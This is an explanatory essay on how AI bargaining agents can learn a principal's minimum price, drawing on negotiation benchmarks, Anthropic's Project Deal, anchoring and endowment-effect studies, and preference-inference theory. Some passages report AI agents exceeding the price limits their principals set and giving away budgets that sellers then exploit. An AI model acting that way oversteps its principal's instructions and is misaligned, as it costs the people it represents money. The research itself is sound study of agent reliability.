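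Newer models have done better. TERMS-Bench, a May 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, put 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each against the same simulated opponent. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, committed no serious violations, a category that covers broken price limits and invalid moves. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest violation rate, at 2.1 percent. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, and 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal in these cases.

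Part of the improvement may come from the format. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment talked freely, and GPT-4o judged from the conversation whether they had made a deal. In TERMS-Bench, a model must explicitly choose to make an offer, accept or reject, and it enters any price as a separate number. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, occasionally broke its limits in Zhu and colleagues' experiment but never did in TERMS-Bench. A developer could probably make an agent safer by having ordinary software check each price against the principal's limit before the agent can commit to it.

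A check of this kind would be useful against a determined opponent. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a seller and rewarded it only for its own profit. In one version, when the buyer was an untrained copy of the model, the average sale price was higher than the buyer's limit. Both sides in that experiment named a price at the same time and traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. A sale above the buyer's limit could therefore happen only if the buyer bid more than its instructions allowed.

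### When the limit changes the price

A buying agent can stay within its budget and still overpay. Zhu and colleagues told every buyer to get the lowest possible price, whatever its budget. With the largest budget, 20 percent above retail, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the buyer revealed its budget when the seller asked. The seller then based its offers on the budget, and the buyer accepted.

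Buyers also won smaller discounts as their budgets grew. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets. Some of this difference is automatic, because a buyer with $450 can only buy a $500 product at a discount. The purchases above retail are clearer evidence, since no budget forces an agent to pay more than the listed price. Zhu and colleagues also observed that buyers with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it instead of continuing to bargain.

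The instructions gave the agents a budget, not a reservation price. Someone with $600 to spend on a product that any shop sells for $500 should refuse to pay more than $500.

Numbers other than the principal's limit can also affect an agent's offers. *Used Car Salesbots?* also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, with each model bargaining against itself over groceries. Sometimes one side knew the other's exact limit, while the other side knew only a range of possible limits. The better-informed side did worse in all five models, contrary to what economic theory predicts. For example, when only the seller knew both limits, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer won 70 percent of the surplus.

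The less-informed agents opened near the end of the range most favorable to them. Their first offers went beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides had full information. The better-informed agents made less aggressive first offers and conceded more. Bold offers carried little risk here, because a mutually acceptable price always existed and the agents had several rounds to find it. Still, the result suggests an agent selling Maya's bicycle might ask for more if it were given the range of prices buyers pay as well as her minimum.

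### A floor of $40 instead of $90

Suppose Maya's agent asks what she would pay for a bicycle like hers and records her answer, $40, as the lowest price she would accept. How much this costs her depends on whether the agent uses the $40 only to reject lower offers or also to set its asking price.

One of the simple programs that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison shows how a floor can become a target. With each new offer, it moves 30 percent of the way from its last price to its limit. If it starts at $150 with a floor of $90, its next three prices are $132, $119 and $111. With a floor of $40, they are $117, $94 and $78. Even if the buyer behaves identically, the wrong floor lowers the third price by $33, to less than Maya would accept. In the benchmark's feasible negotiations, this program won 39 percent of the surplus, less than every language model except GPT-4o-mini.

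Language models do not follow such a fixed rule, but a similar calculation works for any agent that wins a steady share of the apparent gains. If its floor is f, the buyer's limit is b and its share is s, the sale price is

p = f + s(b − f) = sb + (1 − s)f.

Each dollar of error in the floor therefore changes the price by 1 − s dollars. The table shows this for a buyer who will pay up to $120. One share is an equal split, and the others are the average shares that three models won in their completed TERMS-Bench deals.

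| Agent's share of the gains | Price with a $90 floor | Price with a $40 floor | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (GPT-4o-mini) | $101 | $69 | $32 |
| 50% (equal split) | $105 | $80 | $25 |
| 61% (GPT-5.5) | $108 | $89 | $19 |
| 70% (Claude Opus 4.6) | $111 | $96 | $15 |

A better negotiator reduces the harm from a wrong floor but does not remove it. With that floor, an agent has to win more than 62.5 percent of the apparent gains to sell for more than Maya's real minimum of $90. Only six of the 13 models in the benchmark did that well on average. This comparison assumes that an agent's share stays the same when its floor changes, which the benchmark does not test. Zhu and colleagues varied buyers' budgets, not sellers' floors, so their results support the example only by analogy.

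An agent that bases its offers on market prices, and uses the floor only to reject low bids, might get $110 from this buyer with either floor. But if the only buyer will pay no more than $70, even that agent needs the right floor, because a floor of $40 would let it make a sale that Maya would refuse.

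## Asking the principal for a price

The simplest way for an agent to get the right floor is to ask Maya. Her answer is a stated valuation, the price a person names when asked what a good is worth to her. Its usefulness to the agent depends on how she arrived at it. She may have settled on a price before being asked, much as the students with $3 tickets already knew what their tickets were worth. She may be predicting how she would feel about a sale that has not happened. Or she may have had no price in mind and worked one out to answer.

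If Maya has already settled on a price, the wording of the question should not change it. If her answer is a prediction, it can be wrong, and if she works out a price on the spot, it may depend on the last number she heard. She would probably say "$90" with the same confidence in all three cases.

### Predicting a selling price

Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, tested whether people know in advance what price they will ask for something once they own it. They showed a mug to 69 students at two universities in Pittsburgh. About half imagined they had been given the mug and filled in a choice list. Everyone then received a mug and filled in a second list, with one row carried out for real.

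| University | Predicted selling price | Actual price, same students | Actual price, students who made no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | $3.73 | $5.40 | $6.46 |
| Pittsburgh | $3.27 | $4.56 | $4.98 |

The students' predictions were about 30 percent below the prices they themselves asked a few minutes later.

Participants in the first experiment had no reason to predict carefully, so Loewenstein and Adler ran a second one with 106 executive students at Northwestern University. Half set a selling price before a coin toss decided whether they got a mug, and the price was binding if they won. They asked an average of $4.16. The other half tossed the coin first. Winners then asked $5.96 for their mugs, while losers, who chose between a mug and cash, valued a mug at $4.05.

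The prices set in advance were therefore close to those of people who had no mug. Loewenstein and Adler measured the error as a share of the gap between the owners' and the choosers' prices:

(5.96 − 4.16) / (5.96 − 4.05) = 0.94.

A score of 0 would mean that people predicted perfectly, and a score of 1 that they made no allowance for ownership. On this scale, someone with Maya's prices, $90 as an owner and $60 as a chooser, would name about $62 if an agent asked her the day before the bicycle arrived.

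The winners' later answers are evidence against another explanation of the $4.16, which is that people who did not yet own a mug had nothing to lose and so may have written down what they wanted at that moment, without trying to predict anything. Once they had their mugs, 17 of the 34 winners wanted a higher price than the one they had set, 14 were content with it and three wanted a lower one. Even so, their average revised price was only $4.69, $1.27 less than owners asked when they had not set a price beforehand. Loewenstein and Adler think the first answer lowered the second.

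They attribute the error to the number of things a person has to imagine. To set a selling price for something she does not have, she must imagine being used to owning it and then imagine parting with it. Maya already has her bicycle, so she can skip the first step. The problem would arise if an agent asked her, before buying her a camera, what price to resell it for.

Owners get little practice at this kind of prediction. In an unpublished 1991 experiment that Loewenstein and Adler describe, people who received an object did not rank it higher among other objects, but they became reluctant to exchange it. If attachment shows only when an owner faces losing the object, Maya may not know how reluctant she is to sell until a buyer makes a real offer.

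### Prices made up on the spot

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec studied how people value products when they have no price in mind. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The student then stated the most they would pay for each product, and a random device determined which of the two answers would count.

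Students whose numbers fell in the lowest fifth would pay an average of $16 for the keyboard, and those in the highest fifth would pay $56. The number affected the prices of all six products. Psychologists call this effect of an irrelevant number on a later judgement anchoring. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, so their relative prices made sense even though the general level was arbitrary.

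To explain this, Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. A price of $25 is in both ranges, so she could answer either way. If she happens to say yes to the ordinary wine at $25, then to be consistent she has to value both wines at $25 or more, and the rare one above the ordinary one. If she had said no, she would have given different but equally consistent prices.

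The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard an unpleasant noise and named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. On average, those who had first considered a payment of 10 cents asked for 40 cents, and those who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of pricing and listening.

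The order of the questions mattered too. In a version with longer noises, people wanted $5.16 for a ten-minute noise if they priced it first, but $7.15 if they had already priced two shorter ones. In another version, everyone considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different noises, in rising or falling order, and the first number had the most lasting effect. For the last noise, people who had gone from 90 cents down to 10 asked for 63 cents, while people who had gone from 10 cents up to 90 asked for 45.

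However, the anchor had no clear relation to how people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream. Maya may similarly be able to say truthfully that she would rather keep her bicycle than her old guitar, without having a firm price for either.

Later experiments found smaller effects. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the stated price, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the social security experiment. At 0.27, the anchor accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in stated prices. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. Sellers seemed somewhat less affected than buyers, possibly because they set their prices by the market, but this difference was not reliable.

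Researchers still disagree about how reliable the effect is. A 2012 study by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found no significant anchoring for any of six products. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, repeated the product experiment with 392 students and found clear effects, but could not explain the disagreement by differences in procedure. Maniadis and two other colleagues also reported failing to replicate the noise experiment, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that those results were consistent with the original. Anchoring probably does affect prices, but the jump from $16 to $56 for a keyboard is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

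The review by Li and colleagues found that stated prices had a correlation of 0.42 with numbers that had some relevance to the good, such as a price someone else had paid, but only 0.21 with openly random numbers. This is the review's most useful result for an agent, which is unlikely to bring up a random number, such as Maya's social security number, but might well say, "Bicycles like yours sell for about $140. What is the least you would take?"

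Part of her response to that figure would be sensible, since it is some evidence of what other buyers might pay. An agent that opens with "Would you take $50?" to get a quick sale is harder to defend. The $50 gives her no information about the bicycle, yet it could reduce the lowest price she then says she would accept.

Asking more questions may not reveal the problem. If the agent also asks about her helmet and her lock, she will probably price them in reasonable proportion to the bicycle, so all three prices will seem to reflect settled preferences. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely and colleagues conclude more broadly that if people do not reliably know what they like, nobody can assume that voluntary trades make them better off.

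### A marketplace built on short interviews

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people stated their prices to an AI agent and then left it to trade their belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each person's agent.

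The agents then posted listings and haggled in an office chat system. They could not consult their principals, and the principals could not step in. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. The employees rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without carrying out the trades. Two of the four versions used Claude Opus 4.5 for everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and they fetched an average of $3.64 more through Opus, a sizeable difference in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went from the same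 seller to the same buyer for $65 in one version and $38 in another, depending on which model sold it.

Participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. Twenty-eight people, each represented once by Opus and once by Haiku, ranked the results without knowing which model had produced which. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents may lose money without realising it. However, the participants were ranking whole sets of purchases and sales, and someone might reasonably prefer the set that contained a lamp she liked, even if it cost her a few dollars more.

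Short interviews also left gaps in the agents' information. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had correctly guessed his taste, but not that he had no use for a second one. One question about what he already owned could have prevented the purchase.

Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively. Their goods sold for about $6 more than other people's, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the advantage fell to about $1, which could have been chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. The prices people stated seem to have mattered more than the bargaining style they requested, although the aggressive sellers may have had better things to sell.

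No participant in the study named both the least they would take for an object and the most they would pay for it, so the results cannot show how much of an owner's asking price came from owning the object. The gap between the two prices may have been small, because the participants had volunteered to sell things they wanted to get rid of. The fairness ratings also cannot show whether the interviews found the right minimum prices, since an owner might call a $55 sale fair even if she would have refused $55 beforehand.

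### When an owner has a reason to exaggerate

Higher stated prices brought the sellers in *Project Deal* more money, so a seller may exaggerate when an agent asks for a floor. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, Maya has no reason to exaggerate, because her figure determines only whether she sells. If her agent also uses the figure to set its asking price, a higher floor brings a higher price whenever the bicycle sells.

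Suppose her agent sells at the midpoint between the floor she states and the buyer's limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $150. If she honestly states $90, the bicycle sells two thirds of the time at an average price of $105. She is $15 better off when it sells, or $10 on average including the times it doesn't. If she states $110, it sells only four ninths of the time, but at an average price of $120. She is then $30 better off when it sells, or about $13 on average.

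With these numbers, she does best to state $110, even though she loses every buyer whose limit is between $90 and $110. A better negotiator gives her less reason to exaggerate. If the agent wins 70 percent of the gains, her best figure is about $104.

If the agent sets its asking price from market information and uses the owner's floor only to reject offers, it removes her incentive to overstate that floor. The agent should tell her this before asking for the floor, because an owner who has sold things herself will otherwise assume that a high number helps.

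### What people put into their instructions, and what they leave out

Two people who want the same thing may instruct their agents differently. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested this by giving everyone the same goal. Each participant wrote instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Participants earned a larger bonus if their agents won more of the $4,000 difference, and they could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting their instructions.

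When AI agents negotiated on participants' instructions, the results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. The text of the instructions explained about 63 percent of the variation. Participants' measured characteristics, such as demographics and personality, explained about 17 percent, although the agents had no access to this information. Imas and colleagues report that using better language models made little difference.

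They call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". They also warn of "specification hazard", the risk that an agent fills gaps in a person's instructions according to objectives she cannot see. In their experiment, a badly instructed agent cost its principal part of a bonus. An owner who has never settled on a price has a harder task, because she must work out her goal as well as explain it.

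*Project Deal* seems to contradict these results, since the choice of model mattered there and instructions to be aggressive did not. Anthropic acknowledges the tension. One possible reason is that Claude interviewed everyone in *Project Deal* in much the same way, while participants in *Agentic Interactions* wrote their own instructions. If so, a good interview might protect people who are bad at writing instructions, but neither study tested this. Anthropic also looked at only one feature of the instructions, their aggressiveness.

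Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas with the same title, adds that the participants saw examples of good and bad instructions, and that the bad ones set strict limits such as a minimum price. Avoiding such limits may be sound advice when everyone knows that the seller can get $18,000 elsewhere. Maya has no such outside offer, so her agent needs a minimum from her.

The principal may not think to give a price. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment, first circulated in 2025, on what people expect a model to do for them. Participants made several economic choices, such as whether to take a risk or wait for a larger payment. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to GPT-4o's average choice.

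On every problem, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Participants also tended to expect the model to choose as they had. Those with more experience of AI did not predict noticeably better.

He and colleagues describe these beliefs with a simple formula. A person expects the model to choose

ρ × (her own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (the average person's choice) + r × (the model's bias),

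where the bias is the difference between the model's choice and the average person's. Someone with accurate beliefs has a ρ (rho) of 0 and an r of 1. A higher ρ means that she expects the model to be more like her, and a lower r means that she expects it to be more like people in general.

Suppose Maya would sell for no less than $90, the average owner for no less than $70, and a model without instructions for as little as $50, so the model's bias is −$20. If ρ and r are both one half, Maya expects the model's lowest acceptable price to be 45 + 35 − 10 = $70. She therefore thinks that leaving her price unstated could cost her at most $20, but it could cost her $40.

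The experiment did not include selling prices, so this only illustrates how the error could work. He and colleagues show in their theoretical model that such beliefs can lead people to hand over decisions they would have done better to keep. They expect people to keep seeing themselves in AI models even after today's systems are replaced, because people with different preferences will keep making different predictions about the same machine. An agent should therefore ask for a minimum price even when the principal has not offered one.

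### Five questions about one bicycle

An agent could ask Maya for a price in several ways. The answers in the table follow from the values of $90, $60 and $40 in the loss-aversion example.

| Question | Maya's likely answer | What may distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price: "What is the least you would take for it?" | $90 | A margin for haggling, or a comparison with the usual price |
| Buying price: "If you had no bicycle, what is the most you would pay for this one?" | $40 or more | Difficulty imagining that she does not own it, or a wish for a bargain |
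| Choice: "Which would you rather have, the bicycle or $60?", repeated with other sums | About $60, or up to $90 if she still feels like its owner | The first sum mentioned |
| Replacement: "If you sold it, would you get another, and what would that cost you?" | A market price plus some trouble | The price of a new bicycle |
| Reason: "Why would you keep it if someone offered $70?" | No price | Reasons for keeping it come to mind first |

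The selling question matches the decision the principal is about to make, and she can answer it without imagining that ownership is different. It is also the question most like the start of a haggle. The agent should ask it without suggesting a number.

A buying price is harder for Maya to give. Loewenstein and Adler suspected that owners would overestimate what they would pay for a thing if they did not own it, for the same reason that non-owners underestimate their selling prices. In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps*, owners overestimated what other people would pay. Maya might therefore say $55 when she would pay only $40, which would make her frame-dependent range look narrower than it is.

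The choice question worked well in the mug experiments because the choosers did not own the mugs. Maya knows she owns the bicycle, so she may treat the cash as an offer to buy it. The agent could try to put her in the choosers' position by asking her to imagine that a relative had left her a choice between the bicycle and a sum of money. It could also start some people at $20 and others at $150. The developer could then see how much the starting sum affects people in general, although Maya's own answers would still be anchored.

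Asking about a replacement can put a ceiling on a sensible selling price. If the principal could buy an equally good bicycle for $75 and would pay $10 to avoid the trouble of finding it, selling hers for $85 would leave her no worse off, so she has no practical reason to refuse $88. If she refuses anyway, she probably wants this particular bicycle or has not thought of replacing it. If she says she would not bother to get another, the bicycle may be worth less than $85 to her in use.

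Maya's reason for a price can show the agent what the price reflects. "They go for $140 online" suggests that she wants to avoid a bad deal, "I ride it to work" suggests consumption value, and "I assumed you would have to come down" suggests that she left room for haggling. The agent should ask for her reason after it has her prices, because the question brings to mind reasons for keeping the bicycle. She may, however, make up a reason to justify a price she has already given.

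A selling price of $90 fits every explanation of the endowment effect, but the principal's answers to several questions together can rule some out. If she names $90 as a seller and would also turn down $85 in the choice question, the wording probably has little effect on her price, and her use of the bicycle or fondness for it probably has more. If her selling price is $90, her choice answer is $60 and her buying price is $40, loss aversion for both goods and money would explain all three.

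An answer of $40 to the choice question is harder to interpret because it fits both loss aversion for the bicycle alone and reluctance to accept a bad deal. Her reaction to recent private sale prices could help the agent tell the two apart.

People's earlier answers influence their later ones, but these comparisons assume that each question gets a fresh answer. In Loewenstein and Adler's coin-toss experiment, winners who had already set a price raised it by 53 cents, less than a third of the $1.80 gap between their first price and the other owners' price. If Maya first gave $60 in the choice question and then moved the same fraction of the way towards her selling price, she would state about $69 instead of $90. The agent would record a narrow range of $60 to $69, and might be confident in accepting $70 only because of the order in which it asked the questions.

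The agent should first ask the question whose answer it will act on. It could then wait a day or two before asking the others, since the principal may rely less on her first answer once she has stopped thinking about it. Asking everything in one ten-minute interview is more convenient, but agreement between her answers is then weak evidence that she has a settled price.

Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement, because people tend to keep their later answers close to their first. If Maya still says $90, $60 and $40, the agent can sell the bicycle for $110 and refuse $35 with little doubt. Whether she would accept $70 depends on how the agent asks.

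## Inferring the principal's value from choices

An agent can also estimate Maya's price without asking her, from what she has bought, sold and turned down. The estimate is called an inferred valuation, the value that best explains a person's choices under some assumption about how she makes them. It can depend as much on that assumption as on the choices. Suppose Maya turns down $70 for her bicycle. An agent that assumes people always do what is best for them will conclude that the bicycle is worth more than $70 to her, but an agent that allows for loss aversion may put its value at $60.

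### Fitting value and bias together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how a program can estimate a person's tastes, beliefs and biases at the same time. It considers many simulated people who differ in all three, and works out how likely each of them would be to make the choices it has observed. It then applies Bayes' rule:

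P(explanation | choices) ∝ P(choices | explanation) × P(explanation).

The last term is how plausible the explanation seemed beforehand. The simulated people usually take the option they value most but sometimes make mistakes, so one odd choice does not rule out an otherwise good explanation.

In one example, someone eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. When the program allowed for people giving in to temptation when a doughnut shop is close by, it put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 percent, which seems reasonable after only three meals. Without that allowance, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts, as a count of her visits would suggest, and had to treat the café visit as a mistake.

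The same method applies to Maya's refusal of $70. The table gives three explanations for it, based on the gain-loss formula and the bad-deal model. In the bad-deal row, her selling price is halfway between her consumption value and the market price she has in mind.

| Explanation | Lowest selling price | Highest price for a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| v = $80, no loss aversion | $80 | $80 |
| v = $60, loss aversion with η = 1 and λ = 2 | $90 | $40 |
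| v = $60, and she believes the market price is $100 | $80 | $60 |

All three predict the refusal, so it does not help the agent choose between them. Knowing the most she would pay for a replacement would help, although her yes or no to a single price might only narrow the list.

Suppose Maya's previous bicycle was stolen, and she turned down an identical one at $70 before buying her current one for $50. The agent gives each explanation a starting probability of one third and assumes that Maya acts as the correct one predicts nine times out of ten. Her refusal to pay $70 is evidence against a value of $80, and her purchase at $50 is evidence against loss aversion, under which she would have paid at most $40. After both choices, the bad-deal explanation has a probability of 82 percent and the other two have 9 percent each.

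This affects what the agent should do next. If it tells Maya truthfully that such bicycles sell for $70, the bad-deal model predicts that her minimum will fall to $65 and that she will accept the offer she has just refused. Under the other explanations, the news would matter only if she were willing to sell the bicycle and buy another.

However, the 82 percent depends on which explanations the agent considered. Suppose Maya is loss-averse about her bicycle but not about money. With the same v, η and λ, she would sell for no less than $90 and pay up to $60, so she would have made the same choices as someone avoiding a bad deal. An agent that left out this possibility would be far too confident. An offer of $85 for the bicycle could distinguish the two explanations, because only someone avoiding a bad deal would accept it.

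### Learning from lottery choices

An AI agent can learn more from people's choices than from their instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then write instructions for an agent while they could see those choices. The participants then made 13 more choices between new but similar pairs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these new choices from a participant's earlier choices alone, and another predicted them from the instructions alone. Participants had a reason to write useful instructions because their bonus could depend on a lottery that either agent picked for them.

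| Information given to Claude Opus 4.5 | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two informative choices were enough to match the instructions. Easy choices, in which one lottery was clearly better, helped less because nearly everyone makes them the same way. The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a question in 13. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75 percent, so Claude seems to have used them about as well as the model did.

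The participants' difficulty seems to have been in describing their preferences. Claude's descriptions did almost as well as the choices themselves and averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' instructions. Ellis and Huang found similar overall results with GPT-5.4, although its descriptions were no better than the participants' own.

Showing the agent a person's choices, instead of giving it instructions, helped most when the person departed from expected utility theory, which holds that people weigh the value of each prize by its probability. Under this theory, someone who prefers a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one should also prefer a 25 percent chance of the smaller prize to a 20 percent chance of the larger one, because both chances have been divided by four. Many people switch to the larger prize instead. The 13 choices could reveal up to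 four such departures. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each departure lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with choices. Instructions may have lost more accuracy because these preferences take more words to describe.

Participants could not tell which method suited them. When one agent predicted better than the other, only 56 percent chose it to act for them, which is not clearly better than guessing. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well, but their expectations were often wrong. When the agents had both choices and instructions to go on and the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time. A principal who supplied both would probably not know that her choice of model affected which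 one the agent followed.

Models also learn some parts of a person's preferences better than others. The April 2026 version of *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-5, Gemini and Claude up to 125 past investment choices by simulated customers and asked for recommendations. GPT-5 learned customers' risk aversion better than their disappointment aversion, the extra weight they gave to the worse outcome. Gemini did best with strongly disappointment-averse customers, and Claude learned from the widest range of customers. The customers followed a formula exactly, so human inconsistency cannot explain the failures. Disappointment aversion resembles loss aversion, the trait that separates Maya's selling price from her buying price, so GPT-5 might also struggle to learn loss aversion.

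A model may also overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and other models of that period predicted more rational choices than people made. An agent with this tendency would favour the simplest explanation of Maya's refusal, which is that the bicycle is worth more than $70 to her.

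### Why an owned bicycle is harder than a lottery

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the earlier and later choices had the same form. Participants owned neither lottery and saw every prize and probability. The agent could therefore predict a new choice from similar old ones without a model of the reasons behind them. Maya's agent may have to predict a sale from a record of purchases, which would require an estimate of how owning something changes her price.

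Her record as a seller is also one-sided. She can sell her bicycle only once, so she must have refused any earlier offers for it. If she refused $70, her minimum was above $70, but it could have been $75 or $500. An advertised price gives the agent an upper limit on her minimum, though probably a loose one. Her sales of other things add information, but she may be far more attached to her bicycle than to a lamp.

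Preference estimates from one setting can fail to predict choices in another, even when the decision-maker is a machine. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) estimated language models' preferences and decision errors from their answers to direct questions, then used the estimates to predict the same models' final moves in several games. In every game, all the models took more money for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in a game about contributing to a common fund.

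### What no amount of behaviour can settle

More data would help Maya's agent choose among the three listed explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour alone can determine what a person values. They describe a person by her values and her "planner", which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes, but an observer sees only the actions.

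Any set of values can produce any behaviour, given the right planner (a rule that turns values into choices). To prove this, take a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person's values are. Maya's refusal of $70 could therefore come from someone who values her bicycle highly and chooses well, someone who cares about nothing and refuses out of habit, or someone who wants to be rid of the bicycle and always does the opposite of what she wants. If each account fits her choices in every situation she could face, observing more of them won't show which account is right.

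Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot identify a person's values by choosing the simplest explanation that fits her choices, as scientists often do with competing theories. Reversing both her values and her planner leaves her behaviour unchanged and makes the description only slightly longer, so a Maya who wants the opposite and always fails to get it is about as simple as the real one. The person who acts purely from habit is simpler than either, because her description contains no values.

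People still manage to judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. An agent needs such assumptions too. A mild one, that Maya's choices usually serve her own ends, is enough to rule out the possibility that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

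That assumption does not settle the cases that matter in a negotiation. Suppose two agents agree that Maya would sell the bicycle for $90 and buy it for $40, and that a feeling of loss explains the gap. One agent counts the feeling as part of the bicycle's value to her, and the other counts it as a mistake. They will predict all her choices identically but disagree about whether selling the bicycle for $70 would be good for her.

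### Assuming or learning the bias

The obvious remedy is to assume a particular bias and correct for it, but researchers disagree about how badly this can go wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very small errors in a model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a similar result for the worst case but argue that that case is unlikely in practice, because the person would have to depart from the model at exactly the choices the agent happens to see.

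They also give a condition under which the average squared error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, once raising a value has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely. Selling a bicycle probably meets this condition, since Maya should be less likely to sell it the more she values it. In their tests, including one with people playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the values.

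Maya's case shows how both results can be right. If she is loss-averse, her value is her selling price divided by her loss multiple. With a selling price of $90, assuming a multiple of 1.5 when it is really 1.6 gives $60 instead of about $56, a small error. If she is avoiding a bad deal, her value is

v = (price − αr) / (1 − α),

where r is the market price she has in mind and α is its weight in her selling price. Suppose the agent thinks r is $100 when it is really $110. With α at one half, its estimate of her value is $10 too high. With α at 0.8, it is $40 too high, because her selling price then depends so little on her value that the agent has to magnify what remains.

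Some biases can make a person's preferences easier to infer than if she were rational, provided the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who has to pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from her behaviour. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

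An agent could instead try to learn the bias from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to learn the biases of simulated people in a simple navigation task. One method first learned the bias from tasks where the researchers already knew the person's goals. The other assumed that the person was close to rational. Both assumed that the person's bias was the same across similar tasks. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the networks planned imprecisely, which lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Better networks might reduce that loss, but the methods would still need their assumptions.

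An agent could measure Maya's bias on something whose value to her it knows, such as a voucher she can exchange for a fixed sum. It would probably find no bias, because tokens of this kind showed no endowment effect in the mug experiments, and it would then treat her $90 for the bicycle as unbiased.

### Comparing choices across frames

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, avoid choosing a particular model of bias. They assume that someone who would choose the same option under every frame prefers it. Their example is a company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40 percent of customers agree when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out. If making an option the default never pushes anyone away from it, 40 percent would agree either way, 35 percent would refuse either way, and 25 percent follow the default. Among the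 consistent customers, 40 out of 75, or 53 percent, want to share their data. The choices of the other 25 percent do not show what they want.

For Maya, the method settles only offers outside her frame-dependent range. The offers inside that range, such as $70, are the ones that are difficult for an agent.

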